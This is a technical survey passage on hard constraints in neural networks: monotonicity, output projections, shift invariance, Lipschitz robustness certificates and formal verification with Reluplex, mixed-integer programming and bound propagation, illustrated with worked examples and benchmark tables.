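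Requiring non-negative weights excludes more functions than monotonicity requires. With ReLU units, such weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. The function min(x1, 0.5) is monotone, but it rises and then levels off, so the network cannot represent it. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) solves this by alternating ReLU with its reflection, min(t, 0), from layer to layer. The network can then represent the function as 0.5 + min(x1 − 0.5, 0). Four such layers are enough to approximate any monotone function, although the sign constraint makes training more sensitive to the starting weights.

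### Limits on the output

A limit on the output is the easiest property to build in, because a designer can impose it in the last layer. The output s exceeded 1.98 on about 0.5% of the square, but replacing it with min(s, 1.98) guarantees the limit everywhere, for any weights.

For several outputs, the clamp becomes a projection, which moves the raw output to the nearest point of an allowed set. If two motors may draw at most 10 units of power between them and the network outputs 7 and 5, the projection returns 6 and 4. *Pinet* (2025) builds projection layers for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The set can depend on the input, which matters for control because the safe range of steering angles depends on where the vehicle is.

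*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) points out that the soft alternative, penalising violations during training, does not guarantee that the constraint holds afterwards. It uses a layer called HardNet, which corrects a violation by moving the output parallel to the boundaries of the constraints it already meets, so that the correction does not violate those. Curved constraints are harder, because there may be no practical way to compute the nearest allowed point. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) replace such constraints with straight-line approximations and correct the output repeatedly. They prove that this meets the constraints to any chosen tolerance, but only under certain regularity conditions. A designer using it would have to check those conditions and leave a small safety margin.

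Clamping can also hinder training. Wherever min(s, 1.98) returns 1.98, a small change to the weights doesn't change the output, so training gets no signal about how to improve it. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes the quality of this signal in constrained networks as under-explored.

### How shift invariance leaks

Most convolutional networks do not meet the condition in Azulay and Weiss's proof, because some of their layers keep only every second response to save computation, which is called striding. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with a row of eight pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Replacing each pair with its larger member gives 0 1 0 1. Shifting the row by one pixel, with wraparound, gives 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. The pairs then give 1 1 1 1, so the total doubles from 2 to 4 although the pattern has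 only moved.

Repeated striding makes this worse. In one network that Azulay and Weiss tested, the strides multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so they expected exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. When they shrank 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placed each on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the most sensitive networks changed their top answer almost 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, which look more like training images, the rate was 5% to 14% in three common architectures. They did not search for harmful shifts, so these are average failure rates, and the worst-case rate can only be higher.

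Zhang's remedy, which comes from signal processing, is to blur the responses before discarding any. In his example, the two results become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which have the same total. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, blurring raised the share of images that received the same label under two random shifts by up to 2.1 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by up to 0.9 points, which Zhang had not expected because blurring removes information.

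Blurring still does not guarantee invariance, because a later ReLU can undo its effect. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 and applies ReLU, the first row becomes 0 0.25 0 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so the totals differ again. Whether this happens depends on the learned weights. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift changed the answers of Zhang's blurred networks about 15% of the time when they shrank the photographs. Removing all the strides restores the guarantee. A network without strides was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as its strided counterpart, but this approach requires too much computation for large images.

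Translation invariance can also fail at the borders of the image. A filter there extends past the image, and designers usually fill in the missing pixels with zeros. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that convolutional layers can exploit such boundary effects to detect absolute position, and *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) identifies padding with zeros as a key source of this information. For example, a filter that responds to changes between dark and bright will respond along the border of any bright photograph, so the network can detect how far an object is from the border.

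### Later repairs

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, kept the strides but changed which responses the network keeps. Keeping every second response in each direction leaves a choice of four grids, and a one-pixel shift only moves values from one grid to another. Their method keeps the grid with the largest sum of squares, so it selects the same values before and after a shift. With images that wrap around at the edges, the method raised a ResNet-18 network's consistency on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 100% and its accuracy by two points. Consistency was 100% even before training.

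Two of their results show how narrow the guarantee is. With ordinary zero padding and shifts made by cropping, consistency fell to between 92.5% and 96.3%. On upside-down test images, the network still gave the same answer wherever the picture was placed (100% consistency), but its accuracy was 45%.

The grid method also covers only whole-pixel shifts. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extended exact invariance to fractions of a pixel by replacing the network's usual nonlinear function with polynomials. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tried to do the same for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them. Polynomials reduced its accuracy considerably, so they kept a standard nonlinear function and accepted near-invariance instead. For their larger model on ImageNet, they report:

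| Version | Accuracy | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Accuracy at the worst of 169 half-pixel-grid shifts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive grid | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version is the most robust of the three to half-pixel shifts, but only the adaptive grid has a guarantee, and it covers whole-pixel shifts. All these shifts wrap around, so pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters, so theorems about wrapped images don't apply.

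### What training and architecture make likelier

An alternative to building in invariance is data augmentation, which here means training on shifted copies of each image. Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained this way become invariant to shifts mainly for images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to frame their subjects in similar ways, such as putting a dog's face in the middle. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's prediction for test images framed in these typical ways, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images.

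*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested the claim, made by some researchers, that sufficiently large datasets will close this gap. It used OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on very large image collections. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the worst realistic one-pixel shift changed the label for 15% of images with OpenCLIP, 7% with DINOv2 and 3% with the alias-free convolutional network, whose guarantee does not cover such shifts. A stricter test checked whether each model still picked the same image as the most similar of 1,300 others in the same class. The worst shift changed that choice for 43%, 38% and 10% of images, respectively. The alias-free network's built-in constraint is only a tendency for such shifts, but it evidently still helped.

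Shifman and Weiss's own fix needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring crop, which is usually the same one after a small shift. With this fix, the worst shift changed DINOv2's closest match for about 5% of images, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

These studies don't clearly show whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, the worst one-pixel shift changed the label for 10% of images with a small ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and 6% with a larger version. That gap was bigger than the one between the large ConvNeXt and DINOv2, a transformer. Michaeli and Soudry found that a plain transformer was the most fragile of their models when they shifted the crop, but more robust than several transformers with convolutional features when they shifted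 the image by fractions of a pixel. The plain transformer also had at least three times as many parameters as the other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

Robustness to one transformation need not carry over to another. *What DINO saw* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a modified version that encodes the distances between patches as if opposite edges of the image were joined. Both models labelled the regions of photographs and were scored on overlap with the correct regions, with 1 being perfect. The modified version scored 0.769 on ordinary images and, as its design implies, the same on images shifted so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite one. On images rotated by 90 degrees it scored 0.445, slightly below the original's 0.456.

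Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, and penalties on steep slopes are also soft preferences, although Lipschitz networks can enforce a limit on steepness as a hard constraint. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on natural variations that tend to cause errors. The version of CLIP trained for robustness did worse than the ordinary version in most cases. It had become robust to the alterations used in its training, but these poorly represented the variation in the tests.

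### Too much invariance

A constraint that is wrong for the task guarantees errors. Suppose x2 in the example network is the position of an obstacle, negative on the left and positive on the right, and the output is meant to steer around it. Because s(x1, x2) always equals s(x1, −x2), the network steers the same way in both cases, and more training data cannot correct this.

Training for robustness can have a similar effect. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a failure that Jacobsen and colleagues described in 2019, in which the input changes enough that people give it a different label but the network keeps its old answer. In an ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, the network changes its answer when people do not.

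Researchers working with handwritten digits used a program that took an image, looked for a similar image of a different digit, and altered the original towards it without changing any pixel by more than a set amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched images. At a limit of 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

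The researchers tested these images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that same limit. On the program's images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, and the network was wrong because it kept the original label, as certified, on images that people labelled differently.

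Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for robustness below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network. The problem therefore isn't confined to limits as large as 0.4, which is far above what researchers usually choose for photographs. They attribute it to cues in the training digits that are both too robust and too convenient. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps to identify an 8 in this collection and survives large perturbations, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made such cues less useful and improved agreement with people, but not to the level of the undefended network.

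A measure of distance would avoid the problem if it placed every image with the same label as the original closer to it than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

A hard constraint guarantees only the part of a functional specification that the designer could write down. A rule such as "total power never exceeds 10" can be the whole specification, and a projection layer enforces it. For "steer around the obstacle", a designer might build in a maximum steering angle and require mirror-image scenes to produce mirror-image steering, but a network with random weights would satisfy both constraints and still hit the obstacle.

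## What does bounding a network's sensitivity guarantee?

A designer can impose a hard limit on how fast a network's scores change as its input changes. This requires no knowledge of the task, such as a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. With such a limit, a single run of the network gives both a prediction and a radius around the input within which that prediction cannot change.

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the largest factor by which F can magnify a distance between two inputs. It is the smallest number L for which

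‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Here F(x) is the list of scores, one per class, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.

### The certificate

If a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L and the winning score leads by some margin, the answer cannot change within a distance of

r = margin / (L√2)

This holds because any change δ to the input moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the winner's score and a rival's is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 in the winner's place, −1 in the rival's and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The gap was at least the margin before the change, so the winner stays ahead of every rival while ‖δ‖ is below r.

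Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.6 and 0.3, and L = 1. The margin is 0.5 and the radius r is 0.35. The √2 comes from the smallest change in the scores that produces a tie, which moves both the highest score and the second-highest to 1.85. The size of this change is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.35. With L = 10, the same scores would give a radius of 0.035.

The constant and the radius must use matching norms. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the certificate for general norms. If distance in both inputs and scores is the largest change to any single number, the √2 becomes 2.

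### A global constant and local radii

The constant L is global because it covers every pair of inputs, including untested ones, while the radius r is local because it depends on the margin at one input. Near a decision boundary, the margin is close to zero, so the radius is too, however small L is.

Robustness depends on how large a classifier's margins are relative to its Lipschitz constant L, so a small L alone doesn't make a classifier robust. Any classifier with a finite constant can be turned into one whose constant is 1 by dividing every score by L, which leaves its answer on every input the same. This also divides every margin by L, so the guaranteed radius around each input doesn't change.

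The example network s(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has L = 2. It is steepest where both units are active, because s = 2·x1 there. If a system raises an alarm when s exceeds 1.5, the certified radius is |s − 1.5|/2, without the √2 because there is only one score. At (0.5, 0.3), where s = 1, the radius is 0.25. This radius is exact, because moving right by 0.25 brings s to 1.5. At (−0.5, 0), where s = 0, the certified radius is 0.75, although the nearest alarm is 1.25 away. The certificate is correct but underestimates the distance because it is computed from the maximum slope of 2, while s is flat around that point.

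The same caution defeats the attempt to prove that s is at most 2.5 on the square. At the centre s = 0, and the corners are √2 away, so the constant gives an upper bound of 2√2, or about 2.83. The bound combines the steepest slope with the longest distance, but these lie in different directions. Towards the corner (1, 1) the slope is only √2, and s reaches 2. (Applying the constant around several points instead of one would tighten the bound.)

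A designer could instead build in a limit of L = 1.7 and keep s at zero in the centre. Every such network stays below 2.41 on the square, so the claim would still hold after any retraining. But this constraint would also exclude the example network, which satisfies the claim.

### Why ordinary networks get loose bounds

Using the certificate requires L or an upper bound on it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound with less computation. The constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

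The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 10 and x2 by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return positive inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. A certified radius based on the product would be 100 times too small, and more layers of this kind would increase the error.

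LipSDP gives tighter bounds by using semidefinite programming, a form of mathematical optimisation, to consider the layers together. Its main step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of units, as ul Abdeen and colleagues point out, so their own method replaces the single large problem with smaller ones for each layer.

Even an exact constant would not help if the network is steep. Brau and colleagues show a photograph for which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2. The margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's constant must be at least about 100. A network built to have a constant of 1 has a much smaller margin at the same photograph but a certified radius of about 0.24.

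Orthogonal matrices solve the problem of loose products. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1 and it stretches no direction more than another. The product of the constants of any number of such layers is therefore 1, and misalignment between the layers can't make it loose. In the example network, the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix and the output layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, which is the network's exact constant.

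### Three ways to keep the layers orthogonal

A penalty is the simplest approach. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix I, which is zero when W is orthogonal. With suitable settings, each step on this penalty replaces W by

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

This moves every singular value towards 1. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. But running the correction until it converges after every training update would take too long, so in practice the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Because the penalty is only a soft constraint, anyone who wants a certificate still has to compute an upper bound on the trained network's Lipschitz constant. If the program underestimates the constant, the certified radii will be too large.

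A parameterisation makes the property a hard constraint. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the network applies an orthogonal matrix computed from it. Two common formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed:

- the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …
- the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, and a matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a. The exponential rotates vectors by a radians and the Cayley transform rotates them by 2·arctan(a), so both give a rotation whatever value a takes during training. The computer must evaluate the formula and differentiate through it for every layer at every training step. For ordinary dense layers, it can store the finished matrix once training ends. Convolutions are harder, and some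 methods have to work on the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, which adds computation even after training.

Manifold optimisation builds the constraint into the training step. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line off this surface, so the optimiser moves along the surface instead. If G is the gradient for an orthogonal matrix W, the optimiser computes A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW) and replaces W by W·exp(−αA), where α is the step size. Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too. The network then uses W directly, without a formula inside each layer to make it orthogonal.

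### Activations and losses

Orthogonal layers alone compute only a linear function, so the network also needs nonlinear steps, which can make it less sensitive than the constraint allows. ReLU never magnifies a distance, but it erases all differences between negative numbers. The usual way to build the absolute value from it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This takes two linear layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of √2. The product of these constants is 2, though |x| never changes faster than x. Scaling both layers down to a constant of 1 makes the network return |x|/2.

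GroupSort avoids this loss by sorting small groups of numbers instead of setting any to zero. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the length of the vector they form stays the same. To compute |x|, a length-preserving linear layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), GroupSort puts the larger number first, and a final layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Each of these steps has a constant of 1.

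Training must also produce large margins, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't ensure them. One method subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so the loss is low only if that score exceeds every other class's score by more than the offset. For a target radius ε, a natural offset is L√2·ε.

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, turns certification into a classification problem by adding an extra class that means "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus L√2·ε. If the original classes score 2.1, 1.6 and 0.3, with L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the extra class scores 1.80. This is below 2.1, so the prediction is certified at that radius. At ε = 108/255, the extra class has the highest score, 2.20, so the prediction is not certified. Training with the ordinary loss on all the classes, including the extra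 one, rewards correct answers that are also certified. A later version called EMMA adjusts the offset for each rival class, so that training concentrates on the rivals closest to winning.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, most networks of this kind had at most about 32 million parameters, and enlarging them brought little benefit. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one and two billion. They reduced the computation needed for manifold optimisation by using only the first few terms of the exponential series, which are accurate enough when a training step is small. Each update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. The small errors accumulate, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

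No one has a version of this optimiser that acts directly on convolution filters, so Hu and colleagues removed the convolutions. They proved that a filter applied to a single channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image. With two or more non-zero entries, it can spread two separate bright pixels into patterns that overlap at exactly one position, so the patterns are no longer at right angles as the pixels were. (This reasoning requires filters that are small compared with the image. On an image of two by two pixels, a filter with entries ½, ½, ½ and −½ also preserves distances.)

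LipNeXt's spatial shift module applies this result. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at each position, one sixteenth of the channels then move by one pixel in each of the four directions, and the transposed matrix undoes the mixing. Another orthogonal matrix follows, and then a nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. A learned pattern added to the input encodes position in the image. The pattern is the same for every input, so adding it does not change the distances between inputs. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine neighbouring pixels.

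Hu and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results alongside those of earlier Lipschitz networks. "Clean" is ordinary accuracy, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
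| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. They measure the Euclidean length of the whole change, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 36/255 can alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same change alters each by about two thirds of a step.

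On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
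| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The improvement at radius 1 is substantial. At 36/255, however, the two-billion-parameter network beats BRONet by only half a point with 23 times as many parameters, though BRONet had the help of generated images. A radius of 1 is also small. A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, again alters each number by about two thirds of a brightness step. In Kohli and colleagues' example, the change that made a network classify a sloth as a race car altered each pixel by up to 0.0078. In an image of that size, such a change can have a length of about 3, far outside both radii.

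These certificates are fast to compute. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, applied them to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own radius, but an attacker's change to the whole image is limited to length ε. The attacker can change several pixels' labels at once only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε². If the three least robust pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12, a change of length 0.141 can flip at most two of them. Sorting the pixels by radius and counting how many fit within this limit gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of correct labels. This takes under a tenth of a second for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the researchers found it about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing. The guarantee is pessimistic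 because it assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the scores of length up to Lε, even though many such changes correspond to no actual input.

### Why accuracy stays low

The larger LipNeXt has 57% clean accuracy on ImageNet, far below the 82% of the standard vision transformer that Michaeli and Soudry tested. The limit on L cannot by itself explain the gap, since rescaling the scores of any classifier with a finite L can make L equal to 1 without changing the classifier's answers. It is hard to get large margins and correct answers together.

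Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a simple network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on CIFAR-10. After 3,000 passes through the data, it had certificates for nearly all its training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. This differs from Hu and colleagues' description of earlier Lipschitz networks as often underfitting, which means failing to fit even their training data. Prach and Lampert also built one architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy when trained with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 when trained with another. At least on CIFAR-10, such networks can fit the training data robustly and can generalise well, but nobody has got them to do both at once.

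Prach and Lampert's explanation is that robust learning needs more data. In a problem they constructed, each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. One further coordinate repeats the label as a tiny positive or negative number. A classifier that uses only this tiny coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs, but a small change to the input can erase the coordinate. A robust classifier has to use the rule, which it can learn only for combinations in the training data. Each added coordinate doubles the number of combinations, so the data required grow exponentially, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

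Real photographs, like this construction, contain faint patterns that are useful for classification. The two researchers removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation, and an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. A robust classifier can't rely on these faint patterns, because small changes can overwrite them.

Doubling the training set raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points. At that rate, going from 62% to 90% would take five or six doublings, or roughly 50 times the data, and the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. A generative model can supply some of the extra images. Adding such images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without them lowered its certified accuracy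 at the two larger radii, as the table for CIFAR-10 shows. More data and larger networks therefore seem to work best together.

### Which functions these networks can represent

Some kinds of network made of layers with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function whose constant is 1 as closely as desired. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved this in 2019 for GroupSort networks, with distance measured by the largest change to any coordinate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with residual layers, which add their input back to their output. A residual layer can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|, so it avoids the halving that affects plain ReLU layers.

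Approximating each of a classifier's outputs separately isn't enough, because ten outputs that each have a constant of 1 can have a joint constant as high as √10, or about 3.2. Brau and colleagues describe the general case of several outputs as unknown, although *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* reports an extension to it. These theorems show that a suitable network exists, but it may be very large, and training may not find it.

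### The problem with attention

The method's largest gap concerns transformers. Their central operation, self-attention, replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, using weights that depend on dot products between items. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are unbounded.

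An example with three numbers, 0, 10 and −10, shows why. The simplest version of attention replaces each number with a weighted average of all three, where each weight is proportional to the exponential of that number times the one being replaced. For the number 0, all the products are zero, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If that number rises slightly above zero, the weights shift towards 10 and away from −10, and the average initially changes 67 times as fast as the number does. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, it changes about 6,667 times as fast, and larger numbers increase the factor without limit.

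Limiting the inputs to a fixed range makes the constant finite, but its value then depends on the range. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with a squared distance. This makes the constant finite even for unbounded inputs, provided that the two vectors being compared are computed with the same weights. Their upper bound on the constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

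Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the Lipschitz constant throughout training. A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. To match the 39.4% accuracy of NanoGPT, a standard small language model, on a different benchmark, they needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be much lower, but a certificate can use only a proven bound, and dividing any realistic margin by 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius of practically zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

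## How is a property of a trained network proved?

A limit on how steeply a network's output can change gives a guarantee that holds whatever the network learned, but most networks have no useful limit of this kind. To prove a property of a network without one, a verifier has to analyze its trained weights.

A verifier usually tries to prove a property by searching for a counterexample. To prove that s is at most 2.5 on the square, it searches for a point of the square where s exceeds 2.5. Finding such a point disproves the claim. If the search covers every possibility and finds no such point, the claim is proved. A gradient attack looks for the same kind of point but does not cover every possibility.

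A verifier can cover the infinitely many points in the square without trying each one, because a ReLU has only two states, active and inactive. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard algorithms can find the largest value of a linear function over a region with flat sides.

### Encoding a ReLU

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, represent each unit by two variables, b for the number it receives and f for the number it passes on. A counterexample to "s is at most 2.5" then has to satisfy these constraints:

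- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2
- f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- f1 + f2 ≥ 2.5

All of these constraints are linear except the one on the third line. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, starts from an assignment that breaks some of them and adjusts variables until all the constraints hold or it can show that they cannot all hold. Reluplex extends this method by also letting f differ from ReLU(b) temporarily and then correcting the mismatch.

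The false claim "s is at most 1.98" shows how the repairs work. The last constraint becomes f1 + f2 ≥ 1.98, and every variable starts at zero.

1. The sum f1 + f2 is too small, so the solver raises f1 to 1.98.
2. Now f1 no longer matches b1, which is still zero, so the solver raises b1 to 1.98.
3. Since b1 = x1 + x2, the inputs have to change too, for example to x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.98.
4. This makes b2 equal to 0.02 while f2 is still zero, so the solver raises f2 to 0.02.

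Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found a counterexample, (1, 0.98), where s = 2. The claim with 2.5 is true, so no series of repairs can produce a counterexample to it. After repairing the same unit five times, Katz and colleagues' program splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. If every case ends in a contradiction, the program has proved the claim.

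Mixed-integer programming, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, offers another encoding. Each unit gets a switch d that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any number the unit can receive, ignoring its sign. In a common form, the constraints are

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ M·d, f ≤ b + M(1 − d)

The constraints force f = b when d = 1 and f = 0 when d = 0. General-purpose solvers can work with this form directly, but the choice of M matters a lot. Solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, and the last two constraints then combine into f ≤ (b + M)/2. In the example network M can be 2, which gives a useful limit, but M = 1,000 gives a limit too high to be useful.

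Katz and colleagues compared the approaches on eight simple queries about two aircraft networks, allowing four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, answered three almost immediately and ran out of time on the rest. Four general constraint solvers did worse. However, all eight queries had solutions, which suits Reluplex's repair-based method, and the Gurobi encoding used a "very large" M, which may have slowed it.

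### Why no known method is always fast

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good solver can avoid checking nearly all of them, but it is not guaranteed to. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem in a large class for which no reliably fast method is known.

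Their proof turns a well-known puzzle from that family, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" is 1 − c. A single ReLU then computes the clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The value y is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The ReLU keeps y from rising above 1 when several parts are true. The network sums the y values, so with n clauses its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

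The specification must also force each input to be 0 or 1, since it would normally allow every value in between. The extra check that Katz and colleagues print for this does not work, because it also accepts 0.5. The specification can instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for every input x, since between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and networks trained for a practical task may be much easier to verify. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units into cases narrowed the ranges of the others enough to determine whether each was active or inactive.

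### Bounding the output without cases

Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases. Its simplest form, interval propagation, uses only ranges of values. On the square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and s lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct, but it is too loose to prove the claimed bound of 2.5.

The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores how the two units are related. The first receives 2 only when x2 = 1, and the second receives 2 only when x2 = −1, so they can't both output 2. In a deep network, each layer loosens the ranges further in this way, so the final range can be too wide to be useful.

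Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If z is the number that a unit receives and z lies between −2 and 2, then ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 2)/2, which touches it at both ends of the range. Adding the lines for the two units gives

s ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, s is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still does not prove the property. Tools such as CROWN do the same for deep networks, starting at the output and substituting the lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain, so that terms can cancel.

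### The convex relaxation barrier

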